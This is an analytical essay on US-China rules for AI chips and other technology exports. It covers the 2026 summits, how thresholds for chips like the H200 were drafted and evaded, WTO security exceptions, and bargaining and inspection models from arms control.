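# Enforcing technology-access rules between rival powers

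## What technology-access rules are and where the United States and China stand

A technology-access rule governs which technology one state may sell to, buy from, or operate inside another. Governments have long written such rules for weapons and weapons materials. Since the late 2010s the United States and China have also written them for ordinary commercial goods such as computer chips, phone networks, cars and magnets. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, the same chips can run software that reads X-rays or software that picks targets. Nearly all of these rules are one-sided, in that one government writes the rule and the other works around it or retaliates. Replacing some of them with rules that both governments accept, and that each can hold the other to, is harder than writing one-sided rules.

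Technology-access rules usually start from a list of insecure areas. An insecure area is a sector or product in which a state believes that its rival's access, or its own dependence on the rival, threatens its security. The United States and China often disagree about whether a given threat exists. American officials worry about China's access to advanced chips because of what its military might do with them. They also worry about depending on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics, because China dominates the supply and could cut it off.

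### Withholding and excluding

A government can withhold its own technology from a rival or keep the rival's technology out of its own systems. Governments usually withhold technology through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. They exclude foreign technology through measures such as import bans, purchasing rules and refusals to certify a product for sale.

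In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. The limit had changed by November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, was the best one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry. That same week the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

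The United States excludes some Chinese technology from its own market. The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new telecom equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE in November 2022. In April 2024, Congress passed a law ordering the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the video app's American business or face a ban. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule against internet-connected cars that run Chinese software, starting with model year 2027.

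Like the United States, China both restricts exports and excludes foreign technology. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by putting export controls on rare earths, which cut the supply to the United States and other countries, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By early November 2026 it had also proposed curbing exports of AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

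The motives behind these measures differ, and that affects what each side might trade away. China imposed its rare-earth controls in response to tariffs, so they work at least partly as leverage, which a government can give up in exchange for concessions. The United States controls chips mainly because it fears how the buyer will use them, and a better offer on tariffs does not reduce that fear. In practice the two motives can overlap, since a control adopted for security can also become leverage once the other side wants it removed.

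The two directions also differ in how much enforcement depends on the rival. A customs officer can stop a Chinese car at an American port without Beijing's help. Once a chip has left for China, the American government has to find out what happens to the chip on territory it does not control. Most of the difficulty in enforcing technology-access rules comes from the second case.

### One-sided, matching and negotiated restrictions

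Suppose an American firm makes an AI chip that Chinese hospitals want, and a Chinese firm makes magnets that American carmakers need. Each government fears that the goods will reach the other's military.

A US ban on selling chips to China is a unilateral restriction. The United States needs nobody's consent to impose it and can change it overnight. If a Chinese buyer gets the chips through a dealer in a third country, the dealer may have broken US law, but the Chinese government has broken no commitment, because it never made one, and it has no obligation to explain the purchase.

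If Beijing responds by forbidding the magnet sale, the two governments have matching bans but no shared text. Each decides for itself what its ban covers, what would count as good behaviour by the other, and when to lift the ban. They may agree to suspend their bans for a while, roughly as the trade truce of 2025 and 2026 does for some measures. This is a real step towards a deal, but each government is then making a promise about its own ban, with little agreed about what the other may do with the goods.

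Under a negotiated rule, the United States might allow 1,000 chips to go to one named hospital data centre in Shanghai, provided they stay there and do no work for the military. China might allow a fixed tonnage of magnets to go to named car plants, but none to weapons makers. Each government would then have a promise from the other that it could cite, but both would also give something up. The United States could no longer change the terms alone without breaking its word, and it would have had to tell China a fair amount about what it fears in order to set them.

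Four more terms describe what happens after signature, and the hospital chips can carry all of them.

Monitoring means collecting information on what a party does. The data centre might send a list of serial numbers every quarter. An inspector might also carry out an end-use check there, which is a visit to confirm that an exported item is in the place the buyer declared and is being used as declared.

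Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party complies. Suppose a hospital should have 1,000 chips and an inspector counts 960. The missing forty may have burnt out, be in a repair shop, or have been sold to an army laboratory. Such a sale would be diversion, which means moving a permitted item to a forbidden user, place or use. The count is the same in every case, so someone has to decide what happened, and may wrongly accuse an honest hospital or clear a dishonest one.

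Enforcement covers the consequences that deter violations and the procedure for imposing them. If forty chips appeared to be missing, Washington could hold back the next shipment. Beijing might then dispute the finding and hold back magnets, and the deal could collapse even if the chips were only being repaired. Requiring a month of consultation first would lower that risk, but it would also give a country that was cheating an extra month.

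A third party is any state, international body, firm or expert group other than the two rivals. A Swiss laboratory that does the counting is a third party, and so is a trader in Malaysia who buys the missing forty and ships them on. The term covers possible helpers and possible channels for evasion, and some countries may be both.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced several new bodies and channels. It is easiest to judge separately how far each goes towards a negotiated technology-access rule.

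The Board of Trade came first. The White House announced it after the May summit, together with a Board of Investment, as a way for the two governments to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit* reported that neither the board's starting date nor the list of non-sensitive goods was public at that point. In September the White House said that the board had begun operating. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, China's commerce ministry said the board first met by video on 13 November, with a working group on agriculture to follow. The board's main business so far is a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other. China's cuts would include farm commodities, and American cuts would apply mostly to consumer goods.

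The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the word "non-sensitive" leaves advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls "outside the room", and that the two boards are "a management device" rather than a strategic settlement. That seems right, since the Board of Trade is designed to handle goods that neither government considers sensitive. There is still a case for starting with those goods. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that picking something relatively easy can build mutual trust. Nothing the board has done so far tests whether trust built on soybean trade would carry over to chips.

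The two countries are discussing AI on a separate track. China's commerce ministry said that they held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23 to 25 September. China's official list of outcomes, published by its state news agency (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026), includes a continuing AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two outcomes but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that term (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).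 China's list uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch hardly matters for a friendly exchange of views, but to write a rule that restricts something, the two sides would first have to settle on one name and one definition.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing AI systems and have a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Stan observed that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. In mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and the November round of the dialogue had not yet taken place.

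Compared with the hospital chips, the incident channel amounts to voluntary reporting. Each government chooses what to tell the other, and nobody checks whether it has left something out. The channel can still be useful, because both sides would want to know quickly if an AI system had, for example, attacked a power grid without orders, but it does not help establish where a chip went. There is also opposition in Washington to going much further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An international inspectorate for AI chips would presumably face the same objection.

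The closest thing to a cooperative export rule in the September documents concerns drugs. The Associated Press reported that the White House welcomed China's decision to place export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. According to Xinhua's list, the two countries' police had also worked together on several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects. The parallel with chips is weak because neither government wants traffickers to have the chemicals, whereas the forbidden user of an American chip may well be the Chinese state.

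### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved in the decision.

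The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's English report, Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. The fuller Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), has the same sentence and adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. The public evidence for the military commitment is therefore Bessent's statement. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even taken at face value, it covers how each country uses its own technology, not what either may buy from the other.

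The Shenzhen meeting settled very little on trade and technology. China Briefing reported that it brought no tariff changes. Ng listed AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes, and Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention export controls. The $30 billion in tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which runs to 10 January 2027, now appear to be left for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. China's September list of eight outcomes and the two Xinhua accounts of Shenzhen contain no mutual technology-access rule and no provision for inspections.

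Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States does not want to cut itself off from China's economy: "We just need to de-risk." That is compatible with rules confined to a short list of insecure areas. But he also said that American AI laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this will be slow to bargain over the chips that sustain that lead.

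Getting from here to an enforceable rule would take several pieces of work, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Draft the rule, so that a worry such as "no military use" becomes a statement about particular goods, places and users.
2. Get both governments to accept it, including the inspections, which are likely to be the less welcome part.
3. Check whether each side complies.
4. Respond when one of them does not, without wrecking the agreement over a mistake.
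5. Choose the outside parties who will help, and decide what they may see and do.

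## Turning a list of insecure areas into a rule that can be checked

Suppose the United States and China issue a joint statement naming advanced AI chips as an insecure area. An American official might read it as a promise that China will stop buying chips through dealers in third countries, while a Chinese official might read it as a promise that the United States will stop tightening its ban. The statement alone doesn't establish which chips count as advanced, whether renting one in Malaysia is as serious as owning one in Shanghai, whose records would be used to settle a dispute, who would rule on it, or what penalty a country would face for breaking its word.

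The statement also doesn't change either side's incentive to cheat. Suppose the gain from cheating is G, the chance of getting caught is p, and the loss if caught is L. In the simplest model, a government gains by cheating whenever G is larger than p × L. If a secret stock of chips is worth $10 billion to a government and exposure would cost it $30 billion, it gains by cheating as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. Naming chips as insecure changes none of these numbers. If anything, it suggests that G is large, since governments tend to list the technologies they think matter most for military power. Good drafting mostly raises p, because inspectors can only catch violations that the rule defines.

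Agreeing on the list still has some use. In *Distrust but verify* (The China Project, 2019), Cliff Kupchan and Paul Triolo argued that states need a shared and fairly narrow idea of when a technology bears on national security, and then an institution to enforce the norms built on it. A short list at least keeps ordinary trade out of the dispute. But even the word "security" needs a definition in both languages. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) reports that former officials and experts from the two countries, meeting in Beijing, noted that the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security and does not match American usage.

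### The parts of a checkable rule

A drafter first has to decide what the rule controls. A rule that names a product, such as Nvidia's H200, is easy to enforce because a customs officer can read a label, but the maker can evade it by selling nearly the same chip under a new name. A limit on capability (any chip above a certain speed, from any maker) prevents this, but both sides then have to trust a measurement. A ban on certain users, such as an army and its suppliers, leaves civilian trade alone and comes closer to what the exporting government fears, but armies can buy through front companies, and anyone can rent a chip over the internet. A ban on certain uses targets exactly what the government fears, but it is nearly impossible to check for AI chips, because from outside the building, training a model to read X-rays looks much like training one to read satellite photographs.

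The more closely a rule targets the actual worry, the harder it usually is to check. Most real rules combine several of these options. The Beijing group recommended sorting goods into civilian and military classes, which would speed up a lot of harmless trade. But a dual-use chip's class depends on who is currently using it, so the exporter would have to keep checking.

The next step is to set a threshold. Everyone who applies a fixed number gets the same answer. A relative limit, such as "two generations behind the best American chip", keeps up with technology automatically, but both sides have to agree on what a generation is, and an American firm could move the limit by changing its release schedule. Leaving the decision to an official's judgement catches products redesigned to get around the limit, but gives the other government no standard to hold that official to.

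A rule that sets a performance threshold for a single chip also needs a way to count many chips together. In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Each card is weak enough to comply with American export rules, but three million of them together may not be harmless. Limited supply may prevent the problem this time, since Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). A cap on the total would address the problem directly, but it needs a conversion rate between weak and strong chips, and the combined power of weak chips is not a simple sum because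 data has to travel between them. The drafter also has to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner, and whether to count those that arrive each year or those present at any one time.

Exceptions need limits. An exception for "scientific research" could make the whole rule ineffective, but capping it at fifty chips per listed university per year would prevent this. Repairs, goods in transit and chips sold before the rule began need similarly limited exceptions.

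Somebody must also be able to change the thresholds. One government could do that quickly by itself, but the other would have little reason to sign a text that its rival can rewrite. The alternative is a joint technical body. The Beijing group proposed one to clarify what the security criteria for export licences cover, along with a process for taking companies and technologies off control lists. Triolo and Qian go further in *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, calling for a permanent board with a standing review of thresholds so that controls adapt continuously. Neither proposal specifies what happens when the experts disagree. If the old limit stays in force by default, whichever side prefers it can stall.

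Finally, the rule must define what evidence proves a breach. It could require the accuser to show that a chip went to a forbidden user, which would protect an honest hospital but is very hard to prove inside a rival's territory. Or it could require the holder to account for every chip and treat any unexplained gap as a breach in itself. That is much easier to check, but it will sometimes punish a hospital for bad bookkeeping.

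### How the chip limits aged

The American limits on AI chips show how fast a numerical threshold can go out of date. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for moving data in and out of the chip. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The drafters had more or less set these thresholds to fit Nvidia's A100, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and has links that ran at 600 gigabytes per second.

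Nvidia responded within about a month with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing score unchanged. The H800 was the newer and much faster H100 with the same modification.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to put a chip under the main control. It also added a test of performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to stop firms from combining small permitted chips into a strong processor. A chip scoring at least 1,600 fell under the main control if its density reached 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then built the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9.

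| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position under the US limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Above both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Under the 2022 link limit, over the 2023 score limit |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Above both 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Under the 2022 link limit, over the 2023 score limit |
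| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Under all the 2023 limits; licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Over the 2023 score limit; open to licensing since January 2026 |

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing score, so the 2023 rule did leave Chinese buyers worse off. But the rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when a firm runs a finished AI model instead of training a new one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence.

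Nvidia built what the text allowed, so it was not cheating. In a negotiated agreement, though, a redesign like the A800 would start a dispute, because one side would cite the numerical limits and the other their purpose. A clause forbidding designs "intended to avoid the limit" might cover the next such redesign, but the two governments would then argue about an engineer's motives. Measuring more than one property of the chip and revising the limits on a fixed schedule would probably work better.

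Thresholds also become outdated when the restricted country catches up. Triolo and Qian note that Chinese manufacturers have moved beyond several of the original 2022 thresholds for memory and logic chips. Continuing to withhold what a rival can make at home costs the exporter sales and adds little security. But a government can also present a concession as an update. When the Commerce Department opened the H200 to licensing, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". The new ceiling on the processing score, 21,000, is more than four times the 2023 ceiling.

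### Who judges a claim of national security

Both governments would want a way out of any rule if their security required it, and trade law has long had such a clause. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms traffic and military supplies, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". A member may also withhold any information whose disclosure it considers harmful to those interests, a provision that would be awkward in an agreement that depends on inspection.

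The United States reads the clause as self-judging, so invoking it ends the case. WTO panels have disagreed since April 2019, when one ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel held that a member decides for itself what is necessary, but a panel decides whether an emergency exists. It also required a minimally plausible link between the emergency and the measure. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test.

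A government that invokes security can also lose under this test. In 2020 a panel applied identical wording in the WTO's intellectual-property treaty to Saudi Arabia, which had failed to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports channels. The panel accepted that the Saudi break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between it and the failure to prosecute. In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs, and over a requirement to label Hong Kong goods as made in China, because they found no sufficiently grave emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments. The rulings therefore never took effect.

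In the same month, China filed a WTO complaint about the October 2022 chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security questions.

An essay in IPS Journal proposes dividing the problem by territory. Under this approach, a country may shut Huawei out of its own networks, and outsiders are in no position to second-guess that decision, but banning American firms from supplying Huawei anywhere in the world is harder to justify. The division works fairly well for excluding foreign products but less well for withholding chips, because the United States fears that China's military would use the chips against it, and that danger extends beyond the buyer's territory.

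The 2019 test is a more promising model for a technology-access rule. Each government decides what its security requires, but the text lets it act on that decision only in circumstances, and for a period, that an outsider can establish from facts. Neither government is likely to sign without some exception of this kind. But if the government that invokes the exception is the only judge of whether it applies, the other government cannot rely on the agreement.

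### Drafting the clause for AI chips

"Advanced AI chips are an insecure area" can now become a longer rule that can be checked. The numbers below are only illustrative, and the limits on speed come from the American rule for the H200.

1. The United States will license chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second for sale to listed data centres in mainland China, and China will let them in. Chips at or above either limit stay out.
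2. The chips delivered in a calendar year may have a combined score of at most 3.2 billion, or about 200,000 H200s. Chips that arrive through another country count towards the total.
3. No military body, and no supplier on an agreed list, may own the chips or log in to them.
4. A chip may leave its site for repair for up to sixty days. The site keeps failed chips until an inspector has counted them.
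5. Each site reports its serial numbers every quarter. If it cannot produce a chip, or show what became of it, within thirty days of a request, the chip is missing. If more than 1 per cent of a site's chips go missing in a year, that is a breach, whoever took them.
6. A joint technical group reviews the limits every January. If it cannot agree, the old limits last one more year and then deliveries stop.
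7. Either government may suspend deliveries on security grounds for ninety days, giving written reasons. After that, the other may suspend something of equal value.
8. An outside body that both governments have accepted decides whether a breach has occurred.

The Shanghai hospital with forty of its 1,000 chips missing would be in breach of paragraph 5, whatever had happened to them. The consequences would depend on the penalties. Paragraph 3 is the weak point because the login records belong to the data centre. Paragraph 6 is also a problem, as Beijing would surely notice, because it would let Washington end the sales by refusing to agree.

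The American terms are in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 15 January. It moves license applications for the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The bureau can still refuse an application that meets them.

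The rule is precise about the object and the threshold. It covers chips under the two limits in the draft clause, and its limit on memory speed closes the gap that let the H20 through. The processing limit is again close to the score of a real product, AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

Under the volume cap, the total processing score of each chip model's exports to China and Macau may be at most half the total that US customers have received since the model's launch. The cap therefore grows with US sales, regardless of how many chips China already has. It also seems hard to apply when several exporters sell the same chip, because each must supply evidence about a total that includes the others' shipments.

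An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the work there and have no stake in the deal, and it may test a sample of its own choosing. This is a good way to confirm that a box contains the chip named on the licence, but it doesn't show where the box goes afterwards.

The rule relies on certificates. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military users, describes the buyer's security and customer checks, and lists any planned remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Most of this information has to come from the buyer. The bureau promises to check the certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it cannot give itself a right to enter a Chinese data centre. A buyer that rents out computing power must also not pass on the weights (the file of numbers that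 makes up a trained AI model) to any user not disclosed on the licence, a condition that looks close to unenforceable. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on the chips, and companies such as Alibaba regularly publish models.

According to JD Supra, the revenue share began as a 25 per cent fee that Trump announced on 8 December 2025, and it later became an import duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the licence route runs through the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that applications to send the same chips from abroad to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore enter the United States, are charged the duty, pass the test and leave again. An earlier arrangement for the H20 was much looser. The administration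 announced a 15 per cent share in August 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia said later that month that no regulation set it out. The duty is at least written down, but it has no obvious security purpose and gives the enforcing government a financial interest in more sales.

The largest gap is that China made no promise under these terms to keep the chips away from its military, or even to let them into the country.

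### What reached China

By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had arrived, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The American side does not seem to have been the obstacle, since three people told reporters that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

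Deliveries began in earnest in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per firm and reported that most of it had to stay outside the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which allows case-by-case review only for users located in China or Macau and presumes denial for Chinese firms' sites elsewhere. If the report is right, China was keeping most of the chips off the mainland while the United States was restricting Chinese firms' use of them abroad.

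Beijing is reluctant because it wants to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that in July Chinese officials were planning to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted firms to favour Chinese chips for running them. It also reported that an eight-chip H200 server was selling on the mainland for more than six million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. So when Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, this was probably because of their government's limits rather than a lack of demand.

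According to two unnamed people cited in the same report, about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, when they normally cost tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would cover 80,000 chips, which is closer to the reports of several firms receiving 10,000. The rest of the Hong Kong stock may be unsold or paid for in another quarter, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

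Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Ten months after the rule took effect, its end-use conditions had barely been tested, because few chips had reached the users they covered.

### Signs of a badly drafted rule

Some faults are visible in a text before anyone signs it:

- Two competent people can look at the same facts and disagree about whether there has been a breach. "Advanced chips" and "military use" both fail this test until someone defines them.
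- The limit applies to a property that the maker can change cheaply while keeping what the buyer wants, as Nvidia did with link speed.
- There is a limit for each item and none for the total.
- All the evidence comes from the party under suspicion.
- The text has no default for when talks on new limits fail. This is easy to miss, because at signing everyone likes the current numbers.
- A government can invoke the security exception without giving reasons, accepting a time limit or paying any price.
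- The rule depends on a government that has promised nothing. A drafter can find this fault by going through the text and asking, for each step that has to happen, who has agreed to do it.

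## Getting both governments to accept the rule and its inspections

A rule like the draft clause on AI chips could leave both countries better off, but rivals often fail to sign agreements that would benefit them both. Each may hold out for a version it likes better, or one side may fear the inspections more than having no deal.

### Holding out for better terms

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) described cooperation as two stages in which governments first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, then enforce it. Earlier theorists had mostly studied enforcement and concluded that rivals cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat then has more to lose. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that a long future also makes bargaining harder. If an agreement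 will probably last thirty years, a small improvement in its terms brings benefits for thirty years, so each side has reason to wait for the other to give way.

Suppose the United States wants monthly inspections of data centres and China wants them once a year. Both would take either version over no deal, but each waits for the other to concede. In Fearon's model, the average wait is:

average delay = D ÷ [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

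D is how much more a government gains each year from its own version than from its rival's. Each c is what one side loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In Fearon's example, D is 1, each c is 5 and r is 10 per cent a year. The average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. If the governments care more about the distant future, so that r falls to 2 per cent, the same formula gives an average delay of five years and an 18 per cent chance of agreement in the first year.

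The formula explains why delay happens but forecasts it poorly. It describes the model's slowest outcome, though the model also allows one side to give in at once, and it assumes governments can choose between only two versions. Standard models predict immediate agreement when bargainers can compromise and each knows how much delay would hurt the other. But real governments hide how much delay hurts them, and holding out is one way to show that they can bear it.

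Fearon found that when neither side can see how much the other loses without a deal, the side that loses less holds out longer and tends to get its terms. That could favour China. Triolo and Qian point out that rare-earth processing and magnet production are concentrated and hard to replicate, while chipmaking draws on suppliers in many countries and offers several technical workarounds if supply is cut off. If they are right, American carmakers would struggle without Chinese magnets sooner than Chinese data centres would without American chips. Beijing has been slow to approve H200 imports, which fits this account, but it would also be slow if it were bluffing.

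Deadlines help only when both sides believe they will hold. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, American and European negotiators let three such deadlines pass while they argued about farm subsidies. The January expiry of the US-China trade truce puts little pressure on either government, because they can extend the truce whenever they like.

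Fearon's argument also supports making the first agreement short, since less is then at stake in each term. A two-year chip deal should be easier to sign than a permanent one. But the governments would have to start negotiating again almost immediately, and a government that expects the deal to lapse has less reason to comply with it.

### How much an inspector may see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman observe that a government can let inspectors in to remove a rival's fear of secret cheating, which might otherwise keep the rival from signing. Inspectors also cost far less than an arms race. They argue that governments refuse inspections because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use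 what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

Leaving out discounting and some refinements, the transparency requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λM − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating, λM − k, where λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before anyone can respond, M is the value of success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss. S is the total value the deal creates, which is the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. It withdraws the reward if the programme succeeds and becomes obvious, or if inspectors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded, which they do with probability τ.

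The security requirement is:

E ≤ S − (λM − k)

E is what the inspecting state could gain by using its inspectors' information to attack or race ahead. The inspected state could always expel the inspectors and arm openly, so the deal has to be worth at least λM − k to it. The rest of S has to be enough to keep the inspecting state from exploiting what it knows.

Suppose a secret military AI programme costs $2 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would be worth $100 billion. Suppose also that the deal creates $30 billion of value. The expected gain from cheating is $18 billion. Inspectors need at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the programme, and what they learn while inspecting must be worth no more than $12 billion. The three levels of access below use invented figures.

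| Access to the data centre | Chance of detection | Value of what inspectors learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers by post | 25% | $1 billion | Too little detection |
| Scheduled visits to named rooms | 70% | $8 billion | A deal is possible |
| Any room at any time | 95% | $30 billion | Too dangerous for the host |

If the data centre shared a site with an army command, even the scheduled visits might give away $20 billion worth of secrets, and none of the three options would work. The deal would then fail even though both governments wanted it. If inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could keep opening up until any cheating was sure to be caught. In the basic model, only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

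Iraq is a well-documented example of how inspections can threaten a government's security. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, because the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, his palaces were possible hiding places as well as homes, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

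Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted. Its military stocks were so low that an inspection would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed visits to any missile-related site at any time, but then decided it could not accept such visits to its own factories. It later proposed access to a single Soviet factory. A sensor there, a forerunner of today's information barriers, would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how other missiles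 worked.

The three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of these arms races, but not how much of the spending came from the inspection problem. Fearon reads the 1950s differently, quoting a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return. If the main obstacle was that Washington expected better terms later, better inspection methods would not have produced a deal. American officials who think their AI laboratories will stay ahead have the same reason to wait today.

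### Two tests for dual-use technology

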